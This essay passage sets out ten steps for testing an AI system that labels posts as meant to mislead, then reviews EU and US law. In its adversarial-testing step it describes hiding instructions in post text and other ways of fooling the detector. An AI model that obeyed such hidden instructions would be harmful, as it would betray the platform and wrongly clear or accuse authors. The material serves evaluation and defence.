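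The platform can then ask a few hundred users what the label tells them about an author. If the platform intends the label to mean only that a post repeats a known storyline, but more than one in ten users think it means the author is lying, the platform has to change the wording. If nobody can name evidence that would prove a label wrong, the project should end here, because nobody could count its errors in later steps.

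### 2. Build a test set in which the intent is known

Author-reported labels can cover the parent and the satirist, and assigned intent, where volunteers are told to deceive, can cover deceivers. The test set also needs honest mistakes that are as false as the lies. The platform could produce both from one clinic notice. It would give some volunteers a confusing version and a minute to read it, then ask them to tell their friends what it said. Some of them would misread the notice and write posts that were false but sincere. It would give other volunteers a clear version and ask them to misrepresent it.

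Documented intent comes from records made for another purpose, such as invoices, court evidence or the instructions that the French researchers found in a propaganda article. These cases are the most realistic, but they include only deceivers who left evidence. The platform should therefore report results separately for each of the three sources.

Developers should also test the system on rumours that began after they finished building it. Srivastav and colleagues prepared each of their ten kinds of manipulation in two settings, which differed only in the topic or context that triggered it. They trained simple classifiers on one setting and tested them on the other, and F1 fell below 0.15 for several kinds of manipulation. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that shared only vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

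If testing shows that a system labels honest mistakes about as often as lies, it is detecting falsity, and the platform has no basis for labelling authors' motives.

### Why agreement between annotators is not enough

Agreement among three people labelling a sample of real posts would be cheaper to measure, but it shows only that they apply the scheme consistently. Like raters on Community Notes, annotators who see only the false sentence could all agree and still be wrong about the intent of every parent who believed what they posted.

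Agreement can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as when annotators share a background, a supervisor teaches them the expected answers, or the team discards the hard cases. Extra context can also lower agreement, so an operator who chooses the scheme with the highest agreement may be choosing the one that gave annotators the least context. Low agreement is still a useful warning that a definition is unclear.

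High agreement among people doesn't make a labelling task safe to give to a model, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks, such as identifying a text's stance or political ideology, from 21 social-science datasets. They varied the prompts, collected 13 million labels and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported.

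The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smaller ones for about half. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for recognising humour to more than 65% for some models on ideology and framing, tasks that seem closer to labelling intent. The risk did not correlate with how well human annotators agreed on the task.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could choose among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts to produce a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and to reverse 68.3% of the real effects. Different prompts gave different answers, but prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in the risk of error, and no style of prompt was reliably safer. More capable models made fewer of these errors, though none avoided them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

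A platform can fool itself in the same way by changing the prompt until the system passes. If a detector's true error rate is exactly at the platform's limit, a test at the usual 95% confidence level will pass it by luck one time in 20. If the platform tried 20 such prompts with independent results, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The platform should therefore register its model, prompt and threshold before it opens the test set, and publish every combination it tried, as Baumann and colleagues recommend. It should also rerun the test with paraphrases that someone else wrote, and stop if a reasonable paraphrase pushes the error rate over the limit.

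Baumann and colleagues also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. This supports spending money on a few thousand texts of known intent rather than relying on many doubtful labels. But they treated the human labels as the truth. For intent, that is justified only if the labels come from the authors, a brief or a record.

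### 3. Swap the source

In a source-swap test, the system receives the same text under different author names or descriptions. The main reason to run one is Germani and Spitale's experiment, in which changing only the author's stated nationality lowered models' ratings of identical statements.

A model can label the same post differently from one run to the next, so the platform first needs to measure how often this happens. Suppose it runs 1,000 honest posts twice with the same description of the author, and 10 labels change. It then changes the author's nationality in the description from French to Turkish, and 40 labels change. In 35 of those cases the post gains the label "meant to mislead", and in five it loses it. The platform should not launch the system, because if nationality had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided against the Turkish authors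 would occur less than once in a million tests.

The swaps should include names, religions, outlets and a hostile comment from the user who reported the post. Some facts about an author may legitimately change the verdict, such as a record that the same person controls 40 accounts. The platform should list those facts when it defines the label, and the test should show that no other facts about the author change the verdict.

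### 4. Count wrong accusations in every group and language

If the platform will tolerate wrongly labelling at most 0.5% of honest posts (one in 200), checking 200 honest posts isn't enough to confirm that a detector meets this limit. A detector with twice that error rate would still have a 13% chance of wrongly labelling none of them.

If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of honest posts, the chance that it flags none of *n* posts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, that chance falls to 5% when *n* reaches ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.995, or 598. So if the detector flags none of 598 honest posts, the platform can be 95% confident that the detector's false-positive rate is below 0.5%.

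However, good detectors usually fail this test. A detector with a true error rate of 0.25%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 598 posts. A larger test can allow a few mistakes and still give the same confidence.

| Honest posts tested | False flags allowed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.25% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 598 | 0 | 22% |
| 947 | 1 | 32% |
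| 2,100 | 5 | 57% |
| 3,389 | 10 | 77% |

Ideally, the platform would use about 3,400 honest posts, each by a different author, because a system may misread the same person repeatedly. A detector with the 6.5% false-positive rate that Wu and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro would wrongly flag about 220 of these posts, and the limit is 10.

A detector that is biased against one group can still pass a pooled test. Suppose a tenth of the 3,389 posts come from speakers of a minority dialect, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of those but only 0.1% of the others. The rate for dialect speakers is four times the limit, yet the detector would pass about 60% of the time. Each group therefore needs its own full test in each language, so testing four groups in three languages would take more than 40,000 honest posts. If the platform can't collect enough posts in a language, it can't show that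 the label is safe in that language and should not offer the label there.

A detector that passes its tests may still accuse too many people. If a platform has 1 million posts a month, 1% of them misleading, and the detector catches 60% of those but also flags 0.5% of the others, it will correctly label 6,000 posts as misleading each month and wrongly label 4,950, a precision of 55%. If the 1% is an estimate from investigators who examined 1,000 random posts in depth and found 10 that were meant to mislead, the true share could plausibly lie between 0.5% and 1.8%, and precision between 38% and 69%.

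A detector used to accuse people publicly should arguably have a precision of at least 90%. At a base rate of 1%, it could wrongly flag at most 0.067% of honest posts. To confirm a rate that low, the platform would need to test the detector on about 4,450 honest posts with no false flags, or about 25,000 with no more than ten. It should not deploy the detector if precision, calculated at the lowest plausible base rate, misses the target in any group or language.

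### 5. Measure calibration and abstention

In a well-calibrated system, labels given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The platform can check this by grouping labels into confidence bands and counting the correct ones in each. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If "deceptive" labels given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on a test where half the posts are deceptive, they will be right only about 8% of the time where one post in a hundred is. The platform should adjust its confidence scores for the actual proportion of deceptive posts, and should not deploy the system if the scores still overstate accuracy.

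The test should also include identical posts by authors with different intents, without giving the system any other information. The system should abstain on these because it cannot tell the intents apart.

Leading models differ greatly in how readily they abstain on questions of fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to measure both what models know and whether they recognise what they don't. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

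The table combines figures from that benchmark and two 2026 Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
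| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

A more knowledgeable model can still make more false statements. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the benchmark, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon on its high setting answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrong. For a system that accuses people, Carbon's lower rate of wrong answers may matter more than Fable's higher rate of correct ones.

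These questions are about facts, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still guess at a motive. The figures are a reason to test for abstention, and to run the test at the effort setting the platform will use, since Carbon's rate nearly tripled between two settings. A system that always abstains would make no false accusations, so the platform also has to report how many posts the system labels. The platform should stop if the system often accuses the author of one of the identical posts.

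### 6. Attack the system

The platform should give testers the published definitions, some accounts and a fixed number of attempts, and let them adapt their approach after each verdict. Some testers should try to get misleading posts past the system by rewriting them as sober news, faking a reputable source or hiding instructions in the text. Others should try to get an honest author labelled by using coordinated reports or comments that add no facts.

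The platform then recalculates precision. If the testers' rewriting cut the share of misleading posts that the detector catches from 60% to 20%, precision would drop from 55% to 29%. The platform should stop the launch if precision falls below the target. It should also stop the launch if even one comment that adds no new facts causes an honest author's post to be labelled a "lie", until it has fixed the cause and repeated the test.

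### 7. Try the label on readers

An accurate label can still do harm or achieve nothing, so the platform should randomly assign readers to see a set of posts with the label, with a factual correction such as "The trial is running", or with neither. Some labels should be deliberately wrong, and the posts should have invented authors so that no real person is harmed.

The main measures are whether readers still believe the false claim and what they think of the author. If 40% of readers believe the claim after seeing the correction, and the platform hopes the intent label will reduce this to 35%, the test needs about 1,500 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

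If the label corrects beliefs no better than the correction alone, the platform has no reason to accuse anybody. The trial also counts against the label if readers who have seen the evidence still condemn wrongly labelled authors as strongly as correctly labelled ones, because those readers can't be relied on to catch the system's mistakes.

### 8. Offer notice, reasons and an appeal

Before launch, the platform can run the system without showing its labels to the public. It should tell volunteers when the system labels one of their posts, give the evidence for the label and invite them to appeal. A reviewer who hasn't seen the system's label should then decide the case, with access to whatever the author sends in.

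The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of accuracy, because most people may not appeal. If only a tenth of the 4,950 wrongly accused authors appealed each month and every appeal succeeded, 4,455 false accusations would remain. The platform should therefore give reviewers some falsely labelled posts that it already knows are honest, without telling them which, and count how many of the labels they remove. Appeals are not a working safeguard if reviewers miss more than one in ten of these labels, or decide only after a post has lost its audience.

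### 9. Give outsiders access

Independent testers should receive the test results, including results from abandoned prompts, and be able to submit their own texts to the system. A confidentiality agreement can cover the thresholds and account-linking signals that the platform keeps from the public. The testers should include researchers from communities that the system is likely to misread.

Outside testers should repeat the false-positive test on honest posts that the platform has never seen. The platform should delay the launch if they find a false-positive rate above the limit, or if their contract prevents them from publishing unfavourable findings.

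### 10. Set a rule for withdrawal

A system that passes its tests can become unreliable later, because deceivers adapt, new rumours spread and suppliers update their models. The platform should write down when it would switch the label off and who can make that decision, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the product. Any change of model, prompt or threshold should require a new test.

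Once a month, investigators could examine 300 randomly chosen labels, including uncontested ones. If the target precision is 90%, a system that just meets it would make about 30 errors in a typical month and more than 40 only about once in 40 months, so 41 errors is a reasonable point at which to suspend it. The platform would also have to remove the affected labels, delete them from its training data, and tell the authors.

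### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, whose definitions are reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face. The definition would cover software that inferred from the parent's expression that the parent was lying, but not software that inferred this from the parent's post, though it might cover a system that analysed the rhythm of the parent's typing.

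The Act's stated concerns about emotion inference also apply to text. *Recital 44* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", and notes that people express emotions differently across cultures. People can control what they publish more easily than what their faces reveal, which is a good reason to treat inference from faces more strictly, but it doesn't make inferences from text any more accurate.

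Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition from biometric data in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to inferring intentions, but only from biometric data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text. An employer who used software to infer bad intent from staff emails would therefore not break this particular rule.

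A practice that the EU AI Act doesn't ban may still be unlawful under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to an earlier article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A label on a named author is personal data, and the GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveals political opinions, as a label like "changing political views" might.

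The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes permitted forms of emotion recognition and some tools that help authorities assess visa applications. The visa category could cover an intent labeller that reads only text. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delay. These include telling people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

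One of the European Union's July amendments now lets operators of AI systems outside the high-risk category process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A platform could rely on this to check whether it mislabels members of a religious or ethnic minority more often than others.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, matters more to the platform in the example. If a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people or suspends an account, it must give the author its reasons, including whether it used automated tools. Apart from small firms, platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide them. They must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong.

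Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess risks to freedom of expression and other rights every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

These duties match several of the ten steps, but the law sets no maximum rate of false accusations. The duty to give reasons applies when a platform restricts a post or an account, so a platform that displayed "meant to mislead" beside a post but left its reach unchanged could argue that it did not have to give the author reasons or a hearing.

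### What American law requires

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Digital Services Act. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the platforms' challenge to that law back to the lower courts without settling it. But the Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment can protect, which makes it harder for lawmakers to dictate moderation.

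Federal regulators can still act against false advertising. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-writing detector as 98% accurate, although independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. A company that made a similar claim about an intent labeller would run the same risk, but an operator that published no accuracy figures would not.

Different rules apply to government use. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal. Its memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and agencies can waive the requirements. Visa applicants therefore can't count on these safeguards, although a wrong verdict about their intent could harm them more than a wrong label on a platform would. Constitutional limits on punishing speech also apply,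 but the cases over Catch and Revoke show that people usually have to enforce them in court after the harm has begun.
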